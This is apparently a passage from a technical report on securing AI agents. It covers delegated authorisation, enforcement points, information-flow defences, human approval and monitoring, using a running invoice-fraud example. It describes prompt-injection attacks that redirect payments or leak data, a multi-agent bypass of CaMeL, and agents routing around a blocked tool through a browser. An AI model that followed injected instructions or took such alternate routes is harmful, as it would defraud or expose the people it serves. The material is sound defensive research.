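Step-up authorisation also tends to expand an agent's authority during a long job. Under the rules, a client that asks for a new scope should also request all its earlier scopes again, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. An invoice agent that once needed to delete a duplicate email could therefore keep the power to delete emails long afterwards.

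### Recording who acts for whom

With forwarding banned, the storage service may have no record of the clerk or the agent if the mailbox server uses its own token there. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) noted that MCP had not fully standardised this step and that developers often wrote their own solutions. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used standards for signing in.

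Token exchange offers a standard way to preserve the names. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues defined it in *RFC 8693*, which the IETF published in 2020. Suppose the invoice agent asks the company's purchasing server for an order, and the purchasing server has to fetch it from a database. The purchasing server sends the authorisation server the token it received from the agent, which represents the clerk, and a second token that represents itself. It receives a new token for the database, with contents along these lines:

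```
{
  "sub": "accounts clerk",
  "aud": "orders database",
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "purchasing server",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice agent" }
  }
}
```

The token's "sub" field identifies the subject, the person whose authority the token carries, and its "aud" field identifies the audience, the system that should accept it. The "act" field identifies the current actor, and the "act" field nested inside it identifies the previous one. An auditor can therefore see that the purchasing server acted for the clerk after a request from the invoice agent.

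Jones and colleagues call this delegation. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the clerk, so the database cannot detect that anyone else is involved. If the purchasing server doesn't send a token identifying itself, impersonation is the only possible result.

The record is more useful for auditing than for control. When deciding whether to answer, the database may consider the token's main terms and the current actor, but earlier actors are "informational only". If staff had banned the invoice agent, a database that followed the standard would still answer the purchasing server. The authorisation server would have to enforce the ban by refusing the exchange.

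The standard also doesn't guarantee that authority narrows with each exchange. The purchasing server can request narrower scopes, but each authorisation server's policy determines what it issues. The exchange doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the clerk's token may leave the database token working until it expires. If the authorisation server doesn't authenticate whoever requests an exchange, a thief can exchange one stolen token for several others.

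### Tokens that a holder can narrow

Token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server for every delegation. *Macaroons* (2014), by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, introduced tokens that avoid this call. Any holder of a macaroon can add restrictions, called caveats, that no later holder can remove.

They rely on HMAC, a calculation that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. In a macaroon, each code becomes the key for the next calculation:

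$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, n) \qquad s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, c_1) \qquad s_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_1, c_2) \qquad s_3 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_2, c_3)$$

Here $K$ is a secret stored only in the company's supplier database, and $n$ is a random number that identifies the macaroon. The database adds the first caveat, $c_1$ ("read only"), and gives the invoice agent $n$, $c_1$ and the code $s_1$. Before the invoice agent passes the macaroon to the outside firm's agent, it adds $c_2$ ("supplier 4471 only") and $c_3$ ("until 14:10"). It can compute $s_2$ and $s_3$ without contacting the database. It then sends $n$, the three caveats and $s_3$.

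When the outside agent uses the macaroon, the database recomputes the chain from $K$ and compares the result with $s_3$. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat. To remove the time limit, the outside agent would need $s_2$, which it never received and cannot recover from $s_3$. It can still add a fourth caveat and pass the macaroon on.

A caveat can also require proof from a third party. For example, the database could require a fresh statement from the company's login system that the clerk still works in accounts. Birgisson and colleagues consider such third-party caveats their main innovation and suggest them for checking revocation, among other uses.

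The drawback is that only a service with the secret key can verify a macaroon. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead, so any service with the issuer's public key can verify the token. Holders can still add restrictions on their own.

South regards token exchange as a better fit for centrally managed systems, where it adds delay but gives control and simplifies revocation. Macaroons and Biscuit suit looser networks of agents, but revoking copies that holders have already passed on remains difficult. Both formats also leave it to the holder to narrow a token, so a hijacked invoice agent could pass on its macaroon unchanged. An authorisation server that handles every exchange can require a narrower token.

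### The invoice agent's authority at each hop

In the invoice example, the authority could narrow as follows:

| Holder | Mailbox | Company database | Bank | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | Read, send and delete mail | Read and edit orders and supplier records | Prepare payments up to 50,000 euros | As long as the clerk has the job |
| Invoice agent | Read the invoices folder | Read orders and supplier records | Prepare supplier payments up to 10,000 euros | One hour |
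| Outside firm's agent | None | Read the record of supplier 4471 | None | Ten minutes |
| Outside firm's subagent, which searches the company register | None | Read that supplier's name and registration number | None | Two minutes |

The clerk's consent and the authorisation servers' policies determine the permissions in the second row. These exclude the clerk's editing rights so that a hijacked agent can't change the account number on file. The invoice agent holds three tokens, so a thief who steals the one for the mailbox can't use it at the bank. Either token exchange or added caveats can produce the last two rows. The outside firm's agent receives no payment authority, so an attacker who takes it over with injected text can't use the company's token to pay anyone.

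### A broker that assumes the model is hijacked

South warned in 2025 that agents were starting to delegate to other agents without clear mechanisms for narrowing authority along the way. Dantuluri and Sundi set out to build one. They assume that an attacker completely controls the model's output, and they look at whether the rest of the system still confines the agent. From this they derive eight requirements:

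- a verifier can trace every grant of authority back to a person
- each delegation can only narrow authority
- a token works only for the program it is bound to
- tokens expire quickly
- programs change their keys and secrets automatically
- revocation reaches every enforcement point promptly
- a tamper-evident log connects each privileged action to its chain of delegation
- infrastructure outside the model makes every authorisation decision.

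Dantuluri and Sundi compared these requirements with what four agent frameworks provide. Three are software libraries for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen), and the fourth is MCP's authorisation specification. They ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model. For the others, they inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. None of the three libraries met any of the requirements by default, though, as Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge, none is presented as an authorisation system.

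MCP did better, but its ratings are inconsistent. One table, which covers what MCP provides by default, gives it partial credit for changing keys and for revocation, but none for its audit log. Another, which covers what MCP can provide, gives it partial credit for the log, but none for changing keys or revocation. This difference in scope can't explain why the second table has lower ratings for keys and revocation. According to both tables, MCP has no mechanism for narrowing authority at each delegation, which is the most important finding here.

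The proposed remedy is a broker, an enforcement point between the agents and their tools, written in about 160 lines of Python. Each agent proves its workload identity to the broker. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that is narrower in scope than the old one and bound to the receiving program. Every tool call passes through the broker, which checks the token and logs the chain of delegation. Revoking a token also disables the tokens derived from it.

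Dantuluri and Sundi measured how many actions an attacker could reach through a compromised sub-agent, using 2,000 randomised delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent could reach all 8,100 when agents passed on one broad token, compared with an average of 1.5 when they used the broker.

These figures follow almost directly from the set-up. The broad token covered everything by design, and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks delegated in the simulation. The contrast would have been larger in a larger environment, so Dantuluri and Sundi put more weight on the general pattern that an attacker's reach depends on the delegated task rather than the size of the company's systems. The experiment suggests that their code narrows authority correctly, but it doesn't show how much a real company would gain. A company that already gives each agent its own limited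 account would gain less.

The broker also withstood 11 attacks that its designers devised, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Random guesses would practically never defeat HMAC, so the forged-token test mainly rules out careless programming errors. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. A broker on a separate machine would add network delay, but this would usually be small compared with the time a model takes to respond.

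Dantuluri and Sundi did not test the broker with a live model or connect it to any of the frameworks. They work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. They have not released the code they tested, so nobody else can repeat the experiment. Their design assumes that the broker is secure. Anyone who obtained its secret key could forge tokens for every agent, which would be a common-cause failure.

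### Misuse inside the grant

The broker is supposed to block four threats, including the confused deputy. Dantuluri and Sundi use the term much as Hardy did: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." By that definition, the claim that the broker blocks confused deputies is too strong.

With the altered invoice, for example, the broker would let the payment through because the agent is genuine, the token is valid, the action is permitted and the amount is within the limit.

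The broker would stop the same agent from deleting emails or preparing a payment of 12,000 euros, because both are outside its grant. This matches the more modest goal that Dantuluri and Sundi state elsewhere in the paper, that a hijacked agent cannot exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it. Their tests support that goal but not a general claim to block confused deputies, since the attacker in the invoice example never needs to exceed the grant.

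The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" for a different problem. Its deputy is a proxy server that connects many clients to an outside service under one fixed identifier. After a user has approved the proxy once, the outside service may record the approval in a cookie. An attacker can then register a malicious client with the proxy and obtain an authorisation code without the user's proper consent. The proxy can prevent this by asking for consent separately for each newly registered client. This is worth doing, but it does not stop an agent from following an instruction hidden in an invoice.

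A narrower grant would leave less room for misuse. The company could issue a token that authorises only a single payment of 8,400 euros to the supplier's account on file, which would not cover the fraudulent payment. But whichever component decides what the token contains must take the account number from a trusted record. If the invoice agent requests the token after reading the invoice, it may well request one for the attacker's account. Checking each payment's details when the agent submits it also requires trusted data.

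Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, uses signed records called mandates. An "Intent Mandate" records the user's general instruction, and a "Cart Mandate" records approval of a specific purchase. For work that the user has authorised in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. Much then depends on how the user wrote those conditions. "Pay supplier invoices under 10,000 euros" would allow the fraud, while "pay suppliers only at their accounts on file" would prevent it, as long as something outside the model checks the condition.

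South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. A token good for 20 payments of up to 10,000 euros caps the loss at 200,000 euros. An agent that can make 7,200 calls an hour could lose far more with a token that has no limit on uses, even if it expires within minutes.

### Other organisations and shared agents

South thinks OAuth works well when an agent uses several tools within one trust domain, meaning a set of systems that rely on the same authority for identity. It works less well when the agent crosses into another organisation. South gives the example of a financial adviser's agent that collects a client's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single login system covers all three, so the agent has to prove to the investment platform that the client delegated authority at the bank. One proposal at the IETF would have the agent exchange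 a token from one domain for a token in the next, which would also carry the names of the user and the agent.

Part of this is now in use through MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which became stable on 18 June 2026 (Carleton, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, 2026). An employee signs in once at the company's identity provider, the system that manages its logins. The provider then issues a signed statement about the employee, which the agent's software trades for a token at the MCP server's authorisation server (mcp.directory, *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained*, 2026). Posta, Pathan and Kobler apply the extension to servers that another company runs (*Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*).

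This could let the invoice agent reach the outside firm, if the firm agrees to trust the company's identity provider. It doesn't cover what happens when the firm's agent calls another party's agent. McGuinness (2026) argued in an April draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards provide useful pieces, such as the nested list of actors in token exchange, but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. Until there is one, the two companies would have to agree on the details themselves.

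Some agents also serve several people at once. South imagines a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, so it may reveal salaries to everyone in the chat. Ideally, it would use only the permissions that all the chat's members share. OAuth was designed around one user's permissions, and South found no popular protocol that handles a group's. The invoice agent would have the same problem if the accounts department added it to a group chat.

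### Work that continues after the user has left

The clerk may start a batch of invoices and go home, and tokens tied to the clerk's session may expire before the batch is finished. South describes a longer task, in which an agent spends weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits.

One solution is a refresh token, a second credential that the agent can trade for new access tokens without involving the clerk. MCP's July 2026 rules describe how clients can request one. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, sees this and the clarified step-up rules as support for long-running work, built from methods companies have used for years. The same release has a Tasks extension, which lets a server answer a call with a reference number that the agent can use to collect the result later. The agent still has to present a valid token, along with the reference number,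 when it returns to a protected server.

South's alternative for long jobs is a durable delegated identity, which belongs to the agent and outlasts the clerk's session. An attacker who compromised this identity could act across several systems for a long time, which makes it a more valuable target. Neither approach by itself establishes whether the clerk still wants the work done. If the clerk moves to another department on Monday, the agent could continue under consent given on Friday until somebody notices. A macaroon that required fresh proof of the clerk's role would stop working sooner.

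Sometimes the agent needs a new decision from someone who is away from their computer. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, sends the request to the person's phone or other device. The agent can check periodically for the answer, wait to be notified that it is ready, or receive it directly. While it waits, it can work on other invoices.

The request can include a message describing the action, which helps a manager who has forgotten the background. But a hijacked agent could write "supplier has confirmed its new account" there. It would be safer for the bank, or the enforcement point in front of it, to supply the old and new account numbers.

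### Consent fatigue

Agents can generate far more approval requests than people will read carefully. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it attracts the most clicks. The agent may make hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. If the analyst were asked to approve each call, they would soon do so without reading, and the requests would give little protection.

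For such work, South recommends that an administrator or user set limits in advance, such as a budget and a list of approved targets, and that software enforce them. A person could also approve a general request, such as booking travel to a conference, which the system would turn into specific permissions. Routine actions would go ahead automatically, and unusual ones would trigger a CIBA request.

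Translating ordinary language into permissions is riskier than South suggests. Someone might write "help me with the report, but don't access confidential data", and an AI model would convert this into formal rules. Software can then enforce those rules even if the agent misunderstands the instruction. But if the model leaves a confidential folder off the list of blocked folders, the software will let the agent open it. The user should at least see the resulting permissions before approving them.

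Carleton presents Enterprise-Managed Authorization partly as an answer to repeated prompts, one of the biggest complaints from companies that use MCP. Administrators decide which servers employees can reach, so employees no longer approve each one. This removes many low-value prompts, and security staff are probably better placed than a busy clerk to judge an unfamiliar server. But one administrator's mistake can expose many employees' data at once. The extension also governs only access to servers, so a company still has to decide which individual actions need a person's approval.

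The invoice agent could make ordinary payments to known accounts under a written policy and ask a clerk for approval only when a supplier's account number changes. A clerk who sees one of these requests every week or two is more likely to telephone the supplier before approving it.

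## Checking each action before it is carried out

The invoice agent's bank token would allow the payment to the attacker's account, so the company needs a component outside the model to check the account number in every request. Telling the model to verify the account before paying wouldn't be enough, because the model would do that check after reading the attacker's text.

Common software for building agents leaves this check out. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, inspected the public code of two agent frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can call, but by default none of them checks the values in a call against a policy and blocks the call if it violates that policy. If a developer gives an agent a refund tool and adds nothing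 else, the model sets the amount and recipient of each refund.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with an imaginary merchant. A fixed script, standing in for a hijacked model, issued a request to replace the merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain's ordinary code carried out the request. ScopeGate, an enforcement point that Mellafe Zuvic built, blocked the same request because the new account was not on the operator's list of verified accounts.

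Models differ greatly in how often they make such requests. In a companion test of 27 models, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in an average of 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. A company may well choose a cheaper model for a high-volume job such as processing invoices.

### One payment at the enforcement point

Suppose the company puts an enforcement point between the invoice agent and the bank, and an ordinary invoice arrives:

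1. The model proposes a call. It names the payment tool, supplier 4471, an account number and 8,400 euros. No money has moved, and the enforcement point treats the call as a request from an untrusted party.
2. The enforcement point looks up the policy for the payment tool. If it finds no rule, it refuses.
3. It checks the arguments. The amount has to be below the ceiling and match the order, and the account has to match the supplier's record, which the enforcement point fetches itself.
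4. It issues a permission that is good for one payment and expires within seconds.
5. A gateway in front of the bank verifies the permission, marks it as used and forwards the payment.
6. The enforcement point logs the request, its decision and the reason. It logs refusals too, since they may be the first sign of an attack.

The altered invoice fails at the third step. That step needs careful programming, as Mellafe Zuvic found when an early version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was "NaN" ("not a number"). A simple comparison with the ceiling did not catch this special value, so the corrected version accepts only a finite number within the allowed range. ScopeGate also requires an identifier for each payment, which limits the damage if an agent mistakenly submits the same payment repeatedly.

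### How AGENTCAP decides

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a more elaborate enforcement point for tools connected through MCP. A policy engine issues a signed token for each call it allows, and a gateway verifies the token before the call reaches the tool. The token resembles Hardy's unforgeable ticket, but it lasts only seconds and permits very little.

With each call, the agent declares an intent, such as paying a bill. The policy engine issues a token only if all of these conditions hold:

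- the agent is not in quarantine
- the tool appears in the policy's catalogue
- the protected arguments have acceptable provenance
- the policy allows the declared intent for this tool
- the agent's trust score, which falls after suspicious behaviour, is high enough
- the agent already holds valid tokens for any prerequisite actions in the same session
- the new token would not complete a forbidden combination.

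The declared intent is weak evidence, because a hijacked agent can falsely declare that it is paying a bill. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao accept this. The condition mainly prevents the agent from using a token for a purpose other than the one it was issued for.

The token specifies the agent, session, action, resource and declared intent. It also contains its own identifier, its issue and expiry times, the number of calls it allows, the trust score when it was issued, the prerequisites, the groups it may not be combined with, and a reference to the log entry for the decision. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call, and the agent must already hold a token for reading the balance.

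The token has no fields for the payee or the amount. The policy engine checks the payee when it issues the token, but the gateway later compares only the action and the resource. The design therefore relies on the MCP wrapper, a trusted component between the agent and the tools, to submit the same arguments both times. Adding a fingerprint of the arguments to the token would remove this dependence.

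A policy can forbid combinations of permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send external email can leak the records, so the policy can prevent it from holding both permissions in one session. This works only if the policy also counts permissions whose tokens have expired, because the records the agent has read remain in its context.

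A separate program analyses the policy before anyone uses it. For a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it classified all 28 pairs and found that the policy prohibited six. None of the remaining pairs combined sensitive data with an outside channel. The program also found that no agent could delete a customer, because one rule required another permission for deletion and a second rule prohibited combining the two.

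### A payee that appears only in the invoice

AGENTCAP stops the altered invoice with its provenance check. The policy's author marks some sources as trusted, such as the clerk's instruction and selected fields in the company's own systems. Free text in emails and documents is untrusted. The author also lists the arguments to protect, which in the sample banking policy means the payment recipient. As the agent works, AGENTCAP records the values each source supplies, and it refuses a protected argument if only untrusted sources support it.

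Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay supplier 4471. The agent reads the supplier's record, which contains the account on file, and then the invoice. The hidden line causes the model to request a payment to the attacker's account. The attacker's account number appears only in the invoice, so the policy engine issues no token. If the agent instead requests a payment to the account on file, the payment goes ahead, even if the invoice also contains that account number.

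The check confirms that the account number appears in a trusted source, but not that it is the right number for this payment. If the agent has loaded the records of two suppliers, an injected instruction could send one supplier's money to the other. The sample policy also leaves the amount unprotected, so a false invoice could raise the payment from 8,400 to 9,900 euros unless another rule compares the amount with the order. And if a new supplier's account number appears only on its first invoice, the agent could not pay it until someone added the supplier to the records, which is a sensible rule for an accounts department anyway.

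### AGENTCAP on two benchmarks

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used its 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked cases, in which the agent encounters planted instructions while working. They also used all 1,054 attacked cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks meant to cause direct harm or steal data, and built 51 clean cases from its 17 user tasks. They ran two OpenAI models on the same cases with and without AGENTCAP.

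| Benchmark and model | Attack success rate, without and with AGENTCAP | User's tasks completed under attack, without and with | Fall in tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 72.96%, 69.92% | 2.0 points |

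The largest loss of useful work was 7.2 percentage points, or about seven of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. AGENTCAP blocked calls for reasons such as a missing prerequisite or a protected argument with no trusted support. In a real company, a clerk would have to finish those tasks.

The delay is negligible. Issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds and verifying it took 79.9, so 7,200 calls in an hour would add about one second of computing time.

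The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o were of three kinds. Some only changed the text of the agent's reply, so there was no tool call to block. Others put the attacker's value in an argument that the policy didn't protect. In the rest, the argument was protected, but the value arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

Unprotected arguments and unlabelled fields are mistakes in the policy. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao froze their policies before the tests, so the same gaps were presumably open when they tested GPT-5.4. The zeros for GPT-5.4 are therefore probably due in part to the model, which may have ignored the attacks that would have got through.

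Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test only once, so the results don't show how much the figures vary between runs. They also wrote the policies themselves, using descriptions of the benchmark's tools and user tasks, but a company can't know its agent's future tasks so precisely. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the results only show how well-informed policies perform against attackers who don't know about them. The researchers leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

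### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

AGENTCAP lets the model read the invoice and then checks the actions it requests. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps the invoice away from the model that chooses the actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and extracts values such as the amount. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies policies that developers write as ordinary Python functions.

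This guarantees that text in the invoice can't add a step to the program. If the program only reads the invoice, looks up the supplier's account and pays, the hidden line can't make it email the supplier list to anyone. The text can still influence which existing branch runs, and it can corrupt a value. A program that took the account number from the invoice would pay the attacker unless a policy blocked the payment.

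*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security (2025)* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. However, the privileged model must plan without seeing the documents it is planning for. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL applies its policies only when a call arrives, so a long job may run almost to the end before a missing approval stops it. Their extension checks the program before it starts. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's restricted form of Python still has features that make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

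CaMeL's guarantee also fails when agents pass work to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked three connected CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled the instruction as data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to a notification agent, whose privileged model read the whole request as trusted instructions. The notification agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

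Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with separate channels. Evidently, few of the benchmark's attacks exploit the weakness, but an attacker who knew about it could. The invoice agent would be vulnerable if it pasted text from an invoice into its request to the outside firm's agent.

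Microsoft's Fides, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attaches labels to data and updates them as the agent works. One label records who may have written the data, and another records who may read it. When the agent combines two items $x$ and $y$, the result inherits the stricter labels:

$$\text{writers}(xy) = \text{writers}(x) \cup \text{writers}(y) \qquad \text{readers}(xy) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

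If a payment summary is based on the supplier record and a stranger's invoice, its label includes the stranger as a possible author. Fides can block any consequential call whose label shows untrusted influence, and any message whose recipients are not allowed to read its contents. To keep the agent useful, Fides stores untrusted values in variables that the planning model can pass to tools without reading. The planning model can also have a separate model answer a yes-or-no question about a document, so that the document contributes only one bit to the plan.

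With suitable labels and policies, Fides guarantees that confidential data does not flow directly to unauthorised readers. It does not prevent indirect leaks, so someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may still infer something about what the agent has read.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent and none against Fides with its policies on. This result is weaker evidence for real deployments, because they labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, while a company has to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will appear.

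Fides also lost a lot of useful work, completing 52.5% of tasks in the banking tests without attacks, compared with 98.8% for the basic agent. Many of the failures were intentional, since those tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Better models reduce the loss. In the travel tests, Fides completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with the reasoning model o1. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that stronger models lost less useful work with their version of CaMeL.

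### Policies written by a model

Somebody has to write the rules for each of these designs, and an assistant that takes on new kinds of tasks every hour would need new rules just as often. Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to read the user's request and draft rules about which tools and argument values the task needs. The model proposes changes to these rules as the agent gathers more information.

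A solver, a program that settles logical questions, examines each change. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current policy allows, Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any change that would allow a new call needs approval, so a hijacked policy writer can't quietly add permissions. This doesn't guarantee that the first policy is good or that whoever approves the changes has sound judgement. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the concern that malicious text in a tool's output could cause an update that loosens the rules. The solver detects such a change, but this helps only if the approver rejects it.

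In the main AgentDojo test, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues had set it to approve every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore effectively did not apply, and the result mostly reflects how well the model wrote its rules. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which is a manageable share.

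Shi and colleagues report that Progent causes little loss of useful work, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found a larger loss when they ran its released code on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 59.64% of tasks under attack, compared with 74.88% for AGENTCAP, and stopped about as many attacks. Progent's rules often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted. The comparison is biased towards AGENTCAP because its developers had read the task descriptions before writing their policies.

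Mellafe Zuvic would not accept Progent's approach, because ScopeGate's rules must not come from a model's output, even indirectly. This restriction makes sense for the invoice agent, whose work is repetitive enough for staff to write the rules, but it would be impractical for a general assistant.

### When a person has to approve

A company can send some requests to a person instead of leaving every decision to software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. It also describes two forms of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, one where a person confirms the action and another where the person can change its details before it goes ahead.

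It also matters whether someone can undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing this in the prompt and requiring extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult. The invoice agent would then need extra confirmation for first payments to new suppliers and changes to an account number. Code outside the model has to apply these criteria.

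Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains detailed evidence of consent fatigue among users of the company's coding agent, who approve 97% of permission requests. This figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless.

Researchers ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, they replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

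Anthropic was promoting the classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than real developers would. But even people three times as careful would have missed more than half of the dangerous commands.

Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code asks them to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. Another way to reduce the number of approval requests is to run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where harmless actions can proceed without approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this reduced requests by 84%.

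Some users simply switch the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for a good decision. (Some reports had both problems.)

A request that looks harmless can also mislead a careful reviewer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An injected note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and nothing in the request shows what the file contains.

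Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each review 12 requests, half of which were malicious. Those who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 43.3% for those who saw the exact arguments, and 32.5% for those who also saw the user's original instruction and a full log. A fourth group saw the same facts with a short statement connecting the relevant events, and approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, but the overall benefit of more information is large.

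The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the connected version, compared with 16.3 with the ordinary prompt, and reviewers using the connected version approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Reviewers in a real company would see far fewer malicious requests than these volunteers did, and would probably be less alert.

An automatic gate can also use the records behind the fourth interface. In simulations with two small models, the gate reduced the number of runs with an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate runs with the gate. A company could let such a gate decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a person. It would still need to limit how many cases it sent, because an attacker could submit 40 invoices with trivial discrepancies before the fraudulent one, hoping that the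 clerk would have stopped reading by then.

### Wrong rules and outdated checks

An enforcement point applies the policy even when the policy is wrong. Suppose the policy marks the whole supplier record as trusted, including a notes field, and a clerk pastes in part of an email that appears to come from the supplier. If the attacker sent the email, the fraudulent account number in it would be treated as coming from a trusted source, and AGENTCAP's provenance check would accept it. To prevent this, the company would have to label the notes field separately.

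A rule may also cover only one of several routes to the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. If the enforcement point blocks the payment tool but the agent can also open the bank's website in a browser, the agent may use the website instead. Progent has this kind of gap when it runs as a proxy, because it can't monitor calls to tools built into the agent.

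Even a correct decision can be out of date by the time the action happens. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, the enforcement point checks a payment to supplier 4471 at 14:00 and sends it to a manager for approval. At 14:10, an intruder with a stolen clerk's password changes the account number in the supplier's record. The manager approves the payment at 14:20. If the payment software then looks up the account number again, it pays the intruder.

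Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 AgentDojo tasks with at least two tool calls. They judged that 56 could go wrong if something changed between calls, but did not attack them. Their automatic detector found at best 25% of the vulnerable sequences. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes later work that found exploitable gaps in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change after the agent has planned its next click.

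Lilienthal and Hong had more success combining the check and the action in one operation, which shortened the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. This isn't possible when a manager takes 20 minutes to approve, so the approval should then specify the exact account and amount, and the gateway should compare both with the payment just before releasing it. Hossain and colleagues' gate ties each approval to the reviewed arguments in this way. In the example, the gateway would find a different account number at 14:20 and refuse the payment.

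## Watching behaviour while the agent works

An enforcement point compares each request with a policy. In some attacks every request satisfies the policy, and the harm is apparent only when the requests are viewed together or compared with how the agent normally works. Behaviour verification compares what an agent does with a reference, which may be a set of fixed rules, its assigned task, or its usual pattern. The invoice agent might break a rule by paying a supplier it has not verified, go beyond its task by emailing the supplier list to a stranger, or break its usual pattern by making payments at three in the morning.

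A monitor can make this comparison before each call, when it can still stop the action. It can also review a whole session afterwards, when it has more evidence but can only help staff limit the damage.

### What a monitor can observe

A company usually can't see why a model chose an action, so its monitor works from records of what the agent did:

| Signal | An ordinary invoice | A reason for suspicion |
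|---|---|---|
| Calls | The agent uses the mailbox, the database, the outside firm and the bank | It opens a tool it has never needed |
| Arguments | The payment goes to an account the agent has paid before | The account number is new |
| Order | The agent verifies the supplier, then prepares the payment | It prepares the payment without verifying |
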